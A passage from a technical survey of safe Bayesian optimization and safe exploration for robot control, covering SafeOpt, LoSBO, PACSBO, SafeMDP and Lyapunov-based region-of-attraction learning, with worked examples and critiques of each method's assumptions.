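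After each trial, the algorithm updates the GP and computes the lower and upper bounds for every setting on a grid. The settings whose lower bound is at least J_min form the safe set, and the next trial must come from it. Within the safe set, the algorithm considers two groups:

- Potential maximizers are settings that may be the best. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any setting.
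- Potential expanders are settings whose trial could enlarge the safe set. To find them, the algorithm imagines a trial that returns exactly the setting's upper bound, adds this result to the data, and checks whether any setting outside the safe set would then qualify.

SafeOpt picks whichever setting in the two groups has the widest interval between its bounds. The table gives an invented example with β = 2 and J_min = 0.

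| Setting | Mean μ | Uncertainty σ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.10 | safe, but certainly worse than B |
| B | 1.50 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.80 | potential maximizer |
| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.85 | potential expander |
| D | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.85 | not yet safe |

The algorithm tests C next. C cannot be the best setting, since its upper bound is below B's lower bound, but a good result there could show that D is safe to test. If the GP's errors at C and D have a correlation of 0.5, a result of 0.85 at C would move D's interval to between 0.17 and 1.03. D would then be in the safe set, and settings beyond D might be added later.

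If the lower bounds hold for all settings after every trial, every setting the algorithm tests is safe. Wrong upper bounds can waste trials or make the algorithm miss the best setting, but they cannot cause an unsafe trial. A wrong lower bound causes one only if it leads the algorithm to classify an unsafe setting as safe and then test it.

The original SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L. A new setting a′ enters the safe set if some setting a already in it has a lower bound of at least J_min + L‖a − a′‖. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L because in practice it was one more parameter to tune. This makes the algorithm easier to use, but it then relies entirely on βσ to determine which settings are safe.

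### Thirty flights with one quadrotor

The aircraft was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The algorithm tuned the controller for its position in one horizontal direction, while separate controllers handled the other two directions and the heading. The control law was

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ

where x is the position, r the target position, ẋ the velocity and u the desired pitch angle. The drone's own software, whose workings the researchers did not know, turned the desired pitch into motor commands. Overhead cameras measured the drone's state. In each trial, the target moved by one metre, and the score was the negative of a cost that added up position errors, motion and control effort over 350 time steps.

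The two settings k₁ and k₂ could each lie between −0.6 and 0.1, on a grid of 10,000 combinations. The researchers deliberately included positive values, which certainly lead to crashes. They started from (−0.4, −0.4), which was stable but performed poorly, and still lower values would have made the drone unstable. They wanted the threshold slightly below the starting controller's score, because a threshold equal to that score would not let the algorithm classify any neighbouring setting as safe. (Their printed formula places it at 95% of the starting score. Since scores are negative costs, that is slightly better than the start, so the formula probably contains a sign error.)

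The GP used a Matérn kernel with a length scale of 0.05 for both settings, which reflects the expectation that changing a setting by 0.05 to 0.1 can produce a very different score. The error bound used β = 2.

The algorithm ran for 30 trials, and none of the settings it tested fell below the threshold. It first tested settings close to the starting point to establish which were safe, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. The best controller moved the drone to its new position quickly and smoothly. With the same GP, ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the uncertainty was largest, and those settings make the drone unstable.

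This shows that the method can work on hardware with few trials. But the paper reports only one optimization run, which is little evidence of how often the method would fail. Even a method that fails in a quarter of its runs would probably complete a single run safely.

There is also reason to doubt that the GP covered J everywhere. The researchers set its prior mean at the threshold and its prior standard deviation to 5% of the starting score, which implies that nearly all scores differ from the threshold by less than about 10% of the starting score. A crash would presumably put the score much further below the threshold. The run could still be safe because the algorithm needed correct lower bounds only for the settings it was considering, and it never came near those that would cause a crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged that perfect kernel parameters may be hard to find, and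 recommended cautious ones, such as short length scales and a large prior variance, although these require more trials.

### Counting the violations

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if β comes from one of the proved formulas, so it does not cover a hand-chosen constant such as the quadrotor's β = 2. Later papers chose β = 3 or β = 4. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used such a heuristic. To find out whether this matters in practice, they measured how often the heuristic fails.

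They first tested the bounds alone. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 in the space of a squared-exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, ran GP regression with the correct kernel, and checked whether μ ± 2σ contained the whole function. On average, the bounds missed part of the function for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the bounds failed far more often for some functions than for others. An engineer tuning one machine cannot know whether its performance function is one for which the bounds often fail.

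A missed bound does not necessarily lead to an unsafe trial, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself. They again used 100 functions, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so some settings were safe and others were unsafe. This version of SafeOpt used a Lipschitz constant, which they computed from the true function and increased by 10%.

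| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Proved β, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Proved β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Proved β, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
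| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Final performance is the score of the best setting found, on a scale from 0% at the threshold to 100% at the function's true maximum.

With β = 2, SafeOpt tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. The average over all 100 functions was about 395 runs. This heuristic multiplier is also far below the proved one, which is never smaller than B and so is at least 10 here.

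The second row uses the proved formula but assumes a norm of 2.5 instead of 10. On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs had a violation, whereas the researchers' setting of δ = 0.01 allows 100. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each fixed function, so the average of 0.859%, though within the 1% target, doesn't make up for a function on which the rate is 13 times too high.

These experiments used artificial functions, so they don't measure how often SafeOpt fails on robots. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt-type methods have worked well in practice, including on robots, in brain stimulation and on a particle accelerator. They conclude that these methods, as people use them, are cautious but do not guarantee safety. The lack of a guarantee matters most when a single failure is unacceptable. In that case an engineer cannot tune β by trial and error either, because β is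 supposed to prevent the failed trials.

### Real-β-SafeOpt, and why a very large B is no cure

The simplest repair is to use a proved β, as Fiedler and colleagues do in an algorithm they call Real-β-SafeOpt. It computes β after each trial from the settings tested so far, using Abbasi-Yadkori's formula, and is otherwise the same as the original SafeOpt. Given the true norm, it had no violations in a million runs.

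To use it, an engineer has to know B, a limit R on the noise, the right kernel and a Lipschitz constant. In a test with a length scale four times too long, the paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the rate on the worst function cannot be lower than the overall rate, but both are far above 1%.

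B is the hardest of these to obtain. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeated this warning for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. For example, an engineer may know that a gain has little effect on overshoot, but there is no known way to turn that knowledge into a value for B.

Choosing an enormous B to be on the safe side does not work, because the algorithm can then get stuck at its starting point. The quadrotor's kernel and grid can show how. Suppose that an exact measurement puts the starting score one prior standard deviation above the threshold, and use that standard deviation as the unit. A setting whose score has correlation k with the starting score then has mean k and uncertainty √(1 − k²). With exact measurements, the multiplier is simply B. The setting qualifies as safe if

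k − B√(1 − k²) ≥ 0, which means k ≥ B/√(1 + B²)

For the Matérn kernel with length scale 0.05, this limits how far from the start a setting can be:

| Norm bound B | Greatest distance from the start at which a setting qualifies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.003 |

Neighbouring settings on the quadrotor's grid are about 0.007 apart. With B = 2, the algorithm can move two grid steps away and continue from there, but with B = 5, no other setting on the grid qualifies as safe, so the algorithm cannot leave its starting point. Repeating the first trial would not help, since its result is already exact. A finer grid would allow some movement, but only in very small steps, each of which requires a flight.

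The experiments had the same problem. Even with the correct norm, Real-β-SafeOpt never left its starting setting in 30% of runs, so those runs were safe but tuned nothing. With twice the correct norm, this happened in 68% of runs.

### LoSBO: a slope limit and a noise limit instead of a norm

Fiedler and colleagues then proposed Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which takes the GP out of the safety decision. The engineer provides an upper limit L on how steeply the score can change and an upper limit E on the size of the measurement noise. If a trial at a gives the result y, the true score at a is at least y − E, and the score at another setting a′ is at least

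y − E − L‖a − a′‖

LoSBO adds a′ to the safe set if this number is at least the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0, a result of 1.0, E = 0.1 and L = 20, every setting within 0.9/20 = 0.045 of a is safe. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. Milanese and Novara had used the same reasoning to bound an unknown function between measurements.

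LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which safe setting to test next, so a wrong kernel or β can slow the search but not make it unsafe. The engineer can also change β during the search. In the experiments, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations, almost always started exploring, and found better settings on average than Real-β-SafeOpt. The optimistic β apparently helped, and LoSBO could use it because safety no longer depended on β.

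The researchers recommend setting E to twice the noise limit if a false alarm would cause serious problems. A setting whose true score is just above the threshold is safe, but noise can push its measured score below the threshold, and an operator might then stop the machine. The larger E keeps the algorithm away from such settings.

LoSBO has no proof that it explores everything it safely could, because SafeOpt's proof depends on how the GP and the safe set interact. Like SafeOpt, it needs a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching within a ball around each tested combination of parameters, where the Lipschitz constant guarantees safety. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with up to ten inputs.

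The main objection is that engineers rarely know L or E. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) raise it in *PACSBO* and add that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself delicate. In the experiments above, the researchers computed L from the true function, which nobody can do for a real drone. Fiedler and colleagues replied that L can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and that practitioners have to judge case by case whether the value is plausible. They do not recommend estimating L from trials on the machine, since those trials would already have to be safe.

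I find the reply convincing on interpretability, because an engineer can at least discuss a slope limit in physical units. But near the edge of stability, even a rough value is hard to give. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, illustrate this with the system x(t+1) = ax(t), which settles down if a is slightly below 1 and diverges if it is slightly above. Over 350 steps, the length of a quadrotor trial, a = 0.95 shrinks a disturbance to almost nothing, while a = 1.05 multiplies it by 26 million. An L covering this change would be so large that LoSBO could hardly explore, and the norm would be enormous for the same reason.

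### Estimating the norm from the trials

Tokmak and several co-authors kept the norm but tried to learn it during the search. The norm of the GP's mean is too low an estimate, because the mean is smoother than the true function until the data are dense. PACSBO, their 2024 algorithm, instead generates many random functions that match the measurements up to noise. Each is a finite sum of kernel bumps, so its norm is easy to calculate. A neural network outputs a value for B, and the algorithm checks that it exceeds the average norm of the random functions plus a margin for the limited number of draws. If the check keeps failing, the algorithm multiplies B by a safety factor.

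The estimate becomes tighter with more data. For functions with a true norm of 1, the smallest B that passed the check was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. In another test, the true norm was 2 and both algorithms started from overly optimistic assumptions. SafeOpt kept B fixed at 0.4 and ran unsafe trials, while PACSBO corrected its estimate and ran none. PACSBO also tuned two settings of a real Furuta pendulum, an upright pendulum on a rotating arm, without a failure in its 15 samples.

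The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. Tokmak and colleagues say that this assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, there is little data, and the random functions' coefficients are too small. It is hard to predict a steep drop from measurements taken in a smooth region elsewhere.

The 2025 version replaces the average with a value near the top of the range. With 1,000 random functions and the paper's confidence levels, the algorithm sorts their norms, discards the largest (slightly fewer than 80), and uses the largest that remains, or the neural network's estimate if that is higher. It also estimates separate norms for small cubes around the tested settings. A single norm for the whole domain would make the algorithm more cautious everywhere because of the function's steepest changes, which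 are likely to be in unsafe regions it will never enter.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two, while the guarantee allowed about 20. This is encouraging, but the test functions were generated in much the same way as the random functions behind the estimate. In simulations with up to eight settings, the new algorithm improved every controller without violating the threshold. SafeOpt with a small B often violated it, in one case by crashing a simulated lunar lander. With a large B, SafeOpt mostly explored little or stopped early. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new algorithm completed 30 iterations safely.

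Tokmak and colleagues also proved a joint safety guarantee, which PACSBO lacked. With their settings, the probability that all trials are safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this bound itself holds with 99% confidence. The proof assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. A real machine has one fixed performance function, and nobody knows what distribution it came from. They acknowledge that the assumption essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting, so the probability may not hold for a particular machine.

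Some of the criticism has since come from Tokmak's own papers. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, which Tokmak wrote with Wenzel and Fiedler in 2026, describes all earlier norm estimators as lacking a solid theoretical foundation. It proposes fitting curves through increasingly dense data and extrapolating their norm. For example, if the curve's squared norm is 3, then 3.5, then 3.75 as the spacing between measurements halves each time, each increase is half the previous one. The squared norm therefore approaches 4, and the estimated norm is 2. The theory requires the function to be somewhat smoother than the kernel's space demands, and it requires exact measurements that are safe to take anywhere. An engineer can get such measurements when approximating a controller that a computer can evaluate, but not when testing unknown settings on a drone.

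*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) does not use the norm. The engineer chooses a distribution over functions, and the algorithm draws many functions from it that fit the data. The lowest and highest values among them at each setting become the bounds. This can handle functions with jumps, which the usual kernels exclude. In one example, a standard theorem required 21,338 sampled functions, while a method that counts how many of them determine the bounds needed 674 for the final bounds.

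Here too, the true function has to behave like a draw from the chosen distribution. The safety guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's because it applies to each iteration separately. In the experiments, it gave each iteration a 90% probability of being safe. If the iterations were independent, this would imply only a 12% chance of completing 20 without a violation. The algorithm did complete 20 iterations safely on a real Furuta pendulum, so the bounds were evidently more conservative than the guarantee required.

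Other researchers still assume that they know the norm. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) takes an upper bound B on the norm as given for every agent, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about noise but keeps the one about the norm.

### Allowing a limited rate of violations

Online conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the function by correcting the bounds after mistakes. Yunchuan Zhang, Sangwoo Park and Osvaldo Simeone applied it to SafeOpt in 2023. Their algorithm increases the multiplier β when the rate of unsafe trials exceeds an allowed level and reduces it when the rate stays below that level. If there have been too many unsafe trials, it returns to the known safe settings until the rate has come down.

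This keeps the share of unsafe trials below a chosen limit even if the kernel is wrong and the norm is unknown. The algorithm still needs a safe setting to return to and feedback on whether each trial was safe, and noisy feedback requires assumptions about the noise. However, it learns from violations, so with a limit of 5%, a run of 30 trials may include one unsafe trial. That is acceptable if an unsafe trial means a poor score or a gentle landing in a net, but not in the setting that Fiedler and colleagues consider, where the first violation may destroy the robot.

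## Exploring only where recovery is possible, on Mars terrain and with a pendulum

SafeOpt can jump from one controller setting to any other because the machine is reset before each trial. A robot exploring its surroundings has to travel to its next measurement, and it may drive into a crater where it satisfies every constraint on arrival but cannot climb back out.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore allows a robot to enter a state only if it can also get back. The robot knows where each move leads but not which places are dangerous. A year later, Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the same idea to machines whose response to an input is unknown.

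### Safe, reachable and returnable

SafeMDP, the 2016 algorithm, works on a Markov decision process with a finite set of states and a list of available actions in each. On a map, the states are grid cells and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells. Each cell s has a safety value r(s), and the robot must stay in cells where r(s) is at least h. It starts with a few cells known to be safe and gets noisy measurements of r in the cells it visits. A Gaussian process (GP) models r, so coverage here means that the true r lies within the GP's bounds in every cell after every measurement.

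A new cell s has to meet three conditions before the robot may enter it:

- It is safe. As in the original SafeOpt, some cell s′ in the current set must satisfy l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, where l is the GP's lower bound, d the distance between the cells and L a Lipschitz constant for r.
- It is reachable, meaning that one action leads to it from the current set.
- It is returnable, meaning that a path leads from it back to the current set through cells that all meet the safety condition.

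The algorithm finds the returnable cells by working backwards from the current set. It adds every safe cell that has an action leading into the set, and repeats this until no more cells qualify.

Suppose a rover can climb at most 0.47 m per one-metre step but can drive down steeper slopes, and it comes to a ledge 0.8 m high. It could drive down the ledge but not back up it. SafeMDP rules out the ground below unless the GP's bounds already show that there is a ramp back. The rover need not have driven on that ramp before. This lets it explore more, but a wrong bound on the return route could strand it.

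### The exploration guarantee

Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP looks for expanders among the cells that meet all three conditions. An expander is a cell whose measurement could enlarge this set. SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest interval, sends the robot there by the shortest safe path, and updates the GP with the new measurement. It stops when every expander's interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. The most uncertain expander may be far away, so the robot may have to drive a long way between measurements.

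The theory also intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so a cell that has qualified as safe never loses that status. This is harmless if all the intervals cover r, but if one does not, later data cannot correct the error, because the algorithm keeps the highest lower bound it has computed.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot both never visits a cell with r below h and, after finitely many measurements, has found every cell that any algorithm could certify from the same start if it knew r to accuracy ε. The robot also never certifies a cell that it could not certify with perfect knowledge of r within the safe set. The proof assumes a known norm bound B, a known Lipschitz constant and bounded noise, and it uses the multiplier β that Srinivas and colleagues proved valid. Every starting cell must be safe, and the robot must be able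 to travel between any two starting cells without leaving the starting set.

The number of measurements t is sufficient once

t / (β²γ) ≥ 8N / (ε² ln(1 + 1/σ²))

where γ is the maximum information gain, N the number of cells that can be certified with perfect knowledge, and σ the noise limit. This is a very large number. For 1,000 cells and the accuracy and noise of the Mars test described below, it exceeds a trillion, whereas the test used 525 iterations. The theorem shows that the algorithm does not get stuck for good, but it is no guide to how long exploration takes.

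### The test on Mars terrain

The test used elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, taken by an orbiting camera at a resolution of one metre. The simulated rover had the same limits as the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30° and travel 20 metres before it can receive new instructions. The rover started on fairly flat ground between a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave.

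Safety here depends on the direction of travel, so the researchers assigned the safety value to each move instead of each cell. The value is the height of the current cell minus the height of the next. They set the threshold at a slope of 25°, or a climb of 0.47 m per step, which left a margin of 0.11 m below the rover's limit. The GP modelled the heights with a Matérn kernel (length scale 14.5 m, standard deviation 10 m) and measurement noise of 0.075 m. Before any data, these settings imply a standard deviation of 0.89 m for the height difference between neighbouring cells. At β = 2, the uncertainty about a single step is then ±1.8 m, which is far too large to certify the step as safe, so the rover has to extend the map outwards from measured ground.

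The researchers ran each strategy for 525 iterations or until it attempted its first unsafe move:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | No unsafe move, over 80% of the safely reachable area explored |
| SafeMDP without expanders | No unsafe move, only a small part of the area explored |
| Safety threshold but no return requirement | Soon stuck, with no safe path to the next target |
| Most uncertain move anywhere, no safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
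| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The return requirement and the safety threshold are both necessary, since the strategies that lacked one of them failed in different ways. The strategy without expanders was as safe as the full method, but it used its measurements on ground that could not extend the map.

The test provides less evidence about the probability of failure. Turchetta and colleagues fixed the multiplier at β = 2, aiming to make each iteration safe rather than the whole run. (In the paper's notation, β is under a square root, which would make the multiplier only 1.41.) They also say that they had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. A rover could not safely do this tuning on unknown terrain.

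The transitions are also idealized, since the simulated rover always arrives in the cell it aims for, while a real one may slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the method to random transitions and continuous states. Its continuous version keeps the requirements for arriving safely but relaxes the one for returning. It derives the safe set from the GP's mean, and according to the paper, the GP's settings need extra attention to ensure that distant, unexplored states count as unsafe.

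With some kinds of randomness, no state guarantees a return to safety. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) considers a solar-powered rover whose faults follow a Poisson distribution. Any number of faults is possible on any drive, so no fixed safety threshold is certain to hold. The paper instead looks for the policy with the highest probability of reaching a safe region.

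### An energy that falls at every step

SafeMDP can check a return path because the outcome of each action is known. If the dynamics are unknown, every step of the path is uncertain. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid predicting the path by using a Lyapunov function, which lets them verify recovery by checking a single step.

A Lyapunov function v assigns a number to each state, somewhat like an energy. It is zero at the target, which we can place at x = 0, and positive everywhere else. A policy π is a rule that gives the input for each state, u = π(x). Suppose that one step under the policy always lowers the energy,

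v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x),

for every state other than the target with v(x) ≤ c. The set of states with energy up to c, written V(c), is then a region of attraction. The state cannot leave V(c), because leaving would require the energy to rise above c. If the dynamics are continuous, the energy also cannot settle at a positive value, because the policy would lower it further from there. The state therefore converges to the target.

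For a mechanical system, physical energy is a natural candidate for v. Another is the total future cost of running a policy, which falls at each step by the cost of that step. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this total in their experiment. If future costs are discounted, the total might not fall, but the check described below would detect that. An unsuitable v gives a small certified region, or none, but does not make the method unsafe.

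### From a bound on the dynamics to a bound on the energy

The controller does not know f, but coverage tells it that the next state lies within βσ(x, u) of the prediction μ(x, u). If L_v is a Lipschitz constant of the energy, an error of βσ in the state can change the energy by at most L_v βσ. The energy at the next step therefore lies in the interval

v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v β σ(x, u)

and the energy certainly falls if the top of this interval is below v(x).

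A computer cannot check this at infinitely many states, so it checks a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. Moving from a grid point to a state τ away changes the policy's input by at most L_π τ, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. State and input together then change by at most (1 + L_π)τ, the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and its energy by at most L_v L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The current energy also changes, by at most L_v τ. Every grid point therefore has to pass a stricter test:

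v(μ) + L_v βσ < v(x) − L_Δ τ, with L_Δ = L_v L_f(1 + L_π) + L_v

The margin is proportional to τ, so halving the grid spacing halves it.

The system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + g from the tube example shows the effect. Let the policy be u = −0.5x, the energy x², and the predicted error zero. If g depends on x with a slope of at most 0.2 and x stays between −1 and 1, then L_v = 2, L_f = 1.2, L_π = 0.5 and L_Δ = 5.6. The last two columns give the largest error bound βσ at which a grid point passes.

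| State x | Energy now | Predicted next energy | Largest βσ, τ = 0.01 | Largest βσ, τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.057 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | never passes | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | never passes | 0.001 |

The permitted error shrinks as the state approaches the target. With a constant error bound of 0.1, the point 0.8 would pass, but V(0.64) would not be a certified region because the point 0.4 inside it would fail. This failure is justified because, under the same feedback, an error of 0.1 can keep the state 0.2 away from the target forever, so the state stays bounded but does not converge.

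With τ = 0.01, no point within about 0.27 of the target can pass, however accurate the model is. The method therefore assumes that the first policy already works in a small region around the target, and it uses data only to certify states outside that region.

### Certifying, improving and sampling

The algorithm starts with this first policy and repeats five steps:

1. Adjust the policy to lower its predicted cost, with a penalty where the energy might not fall.
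2. Find the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes the test. V(c) is the new certified region.
3. List the pairs of state and input that are safe to try. The state must lie in V(c), and the top of the interval for the next energy must be at most c.
4. Drive to the pair with the widest interval and apply its input.
5. Add the measured next state to the GP's data.

An exploratory input may raise the energy as long as the next state stays in the certified region. Suppose the algorithm has certified V(0.64) in the example, which contains the states from −0.8 to 0.8. At x = 0.4 it could try u = 0.2, for which the model predicts a next state of 0.6. The energy would rise from 0.16 to 0.36, which is acceptable if 0.36 + 2βσ is at most 0.64, that is, if βσ is at most 0.14. The policy can then bring the state back from wherever it lands. Unlike SafeOpt on the quadrotor, the method does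 not need anyone to reset the machine.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove three main results about this approach. All of them assume Lipschitz dynamics and policies, a given Lyapunov function, and joint coverage.

| Result | Further assumptions | Conclusion, with probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | Every grid point in V(c) passes the stricter test | V(c) is a region of attraction of the real system |
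| Theorem 3 | The algorithm chooses each policy and its c together so that all grid points pass | Every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction of its policy |
| Theorem 4 | g has a known norm bound, the noise is sub-Gaussian, and the algorithm can measure the most uncertain safe pair each time | Exploration stays in the true region of attraction and, after finitely many measurements, covers everything a benchmark algorithm could certify |

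Theorems 2 and 3 work with any well-calibrated model. Theorem 4 needs a GP because its uncertainty has to shrink at a known rate as data accumulate. The benchmark in Theorem 4 starts from the same safe set, knows the next energy to accuracy ε within the safe set, and always chooses the best policy. It uses the same Lyapunov function, so "everything" means the largest region that this function can certify, which may be much smaller than the true region of attraction. (The paper's formula for the number of measurements divides by L_v². This looks like a slip, because a steeper energy function makes the same model error matter more and should require more data.)

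A region of attraction guarantees convergence, but the state might still cross a forbidden area on the way to the target. Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prevents this by capping c so that V(c) lies entirely within the state constraints. Under the policy, the state never leaves V(c), so it never violates the constraints.

### Learning to balance a pendulum

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) presents an earlier version of the method, which kept the policy fixed and learned only where that policy was safe. It works in continuous time, where the energy's rate of change must be negative. This rate depends linearly on the unknown error g, so a GP for g gives a GP for the rate without the loss from the Lipschitz constant L_v. However, the controller has to measure how fast the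 state is changing as well as the state itself.

They simulated balancing an upright pendulum 0.5 m long with a mass of 0.15 kg. The motor was too weak to recover from angles beyond 30°. The prior model was a linear approximation that ignored friction and assumed a mass of 0.10 kg. In that model, the same motor could hold a stationary pendulum at angles up to 43°. The safe region computed from the prior model alone was larger than the true one and included states from which the simulated pendulum would fall.

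The learning algorithm started from angles within 5° and angular velocities within 10° per second. After 100 measurements, its certified region was larger than this starting set but still inside the true region of attraction. Some of the gap between the two regions came from the grid margin, although the spacing parameter τ was only 0.002. A finer grid would have reduced the gap without new data.

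To suit the task, the researchers multiplied a Matérn kernel by a linear one, which makes both the modelled error and its uncertainty vanish at the upright position. This allows the error bound to shrink towards the target, as the Lyapunov test requires, but it relies on the assumption that the real system has no model error there. If an unmodelled force shifts the balance point, the state cannot converge to the assumed target. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that one could then hope to prove only that the state stays bounded.

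The 2017 experiment also learned the policy, a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The simulated pendulum again had a limited motor, and the prior model again had too low a mass and no friction. The first policy was optimal for this prior model, so it applied too little torque to the simulated pendulum, performed poorly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and the new policy brought the pendulum upright far more effectively. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the certified region lay within the true one, which the researchers could calculate because they had the simulator's equations.

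This is good evidence that the certificate, the policy and the data collection can work together, but Berkenkamp and colleagues simplified several parts of the theory:

- They set β = 2 because the proved bounds were too cautious for efficient learning. The energy then falls with high probability at each state separately. A region of attraction needs it to fall at all of them, so the joint guarantee no longer applies.
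- They replaced the joint choice of policy and region, which is intractable, with gradient descent on the policy followed by a search for c. This keeps the safety argument, since the algorithm can return to the previous policy if the region shrinks, but Theorem 4's promise of complete exploration is lost.
- They tried only inputs close to the current policy's, because gradient descent changes the policy gradually and data about very different inputs would rarely help to enlarge the region.
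- They used local Lipschitz constants of the energy instead of a single global one, which does not weaken the guarantee.

Local constants can make a large difference. In the one-number example, x² is much flatter near the target than near 1, so the constant around x = 0.2 is about 0.4 instead of 2. With τ = 0.01, the point 0.2, which could never pass before, now passes with an error bound of up to about 0.04. The zone where no point can pass shrinks from 0.27 to less than 0.1.

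### Finding a Lyapunov function

The theory takes v as given, and the shape of v limits what the algorithm can certify. If v is quadratic, for example, the certified regions are ellipses. If the true region of attraction is long and bent, the largest ellipse inside it may leave out most of the region, and more data would not let the algorithm certify the rest.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, train a neural network as the Lyapunov function, adapt its level sets to the shape of the largest safe region, and demonstrate the method on a simulated pendulum. *Synthesis of Feedback Controller for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2019) describes the Lyapunov function as v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the sum of the squares of the outputs of a network φ, so it cannot be negative. If each layer of φ gives a zero output only for a zero input, v is zero only at the target. These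 properties hold whatever the weights are, so training only has to make v fall at each step. The grid test is the same as before, including its margin. A network that bends sharply to follow the edge of the safe region may have a large Lipschitz constant, which would increase the margin and require a finer grid.

*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together while expanding the region of attraction, and needs much less training time than the method it was compared with. It leaves model error to future work, so its certificate applies to the real machine only if the model is exact. The GP methods, by contrast, allow for any error within the learned bounds.

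### The first policy, the grid and the route to a sample

The first policy usually comes from the prior model. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that most models are accurate near the target and get worse further away, so a policy designed with such a model should work in a small region. This argument is plausible if the model has a pendulum's mass slightly wrong, but it would fail if, for example, the model had the wrong sign for the effect of an input. The algorithm has no safe data for detecting such an error before it first acts. Berkenkamp criticizes approaches that assume a human supervisor or a known backup strategy in every state, because they often "solve the problem by assumption". The stability method still needs such a backup, but only in a small region.

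The grid limits the method to small systems. A pendulum's state has two numbers, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points. A quadrotor's state typically has twelve, which would require 10²⁴ points. The check need not run in real time, because the machine can keep using the last certified policy until the check finishes, but no computer can check that many points. The researchers suggest a grid that is fine only where the test is close to failing. This would reduce the number of points, though a system with many dimensions may have many such places.

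Later work has kept the coverage assumption. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), which aims to make safe exploration more efficient, also learns a well-calibrated probabilistic model, but plans optimistically with it instead of simply sampling where the uncertainty is greatest.

Theorem 4 also assumes that the algorithm can measure any safe pair it chooses, which real dynamics may not permit. To measure the pendulum at 20° and at rest, for example, the controller first has to bring it there, while the certified policy pushes it back towards upright. The limited motor may make some combinations of angle and velocity impossible to reach from inside the safe region. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit any practical scheme, and they propose using any exploration strategy to steer towards the chosen state, then switching to the certified policy at the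 edge of the region. This keeps the machine safe if the bounds hold, but the machine may never reach the state where a measurement would enlarge the region. A controller that plans the route has to predict several steps with a model that is uncertain at each step, and it needs a way back from wherever those steps might lead.

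## SafeMPC, which plans a return to safety at every step

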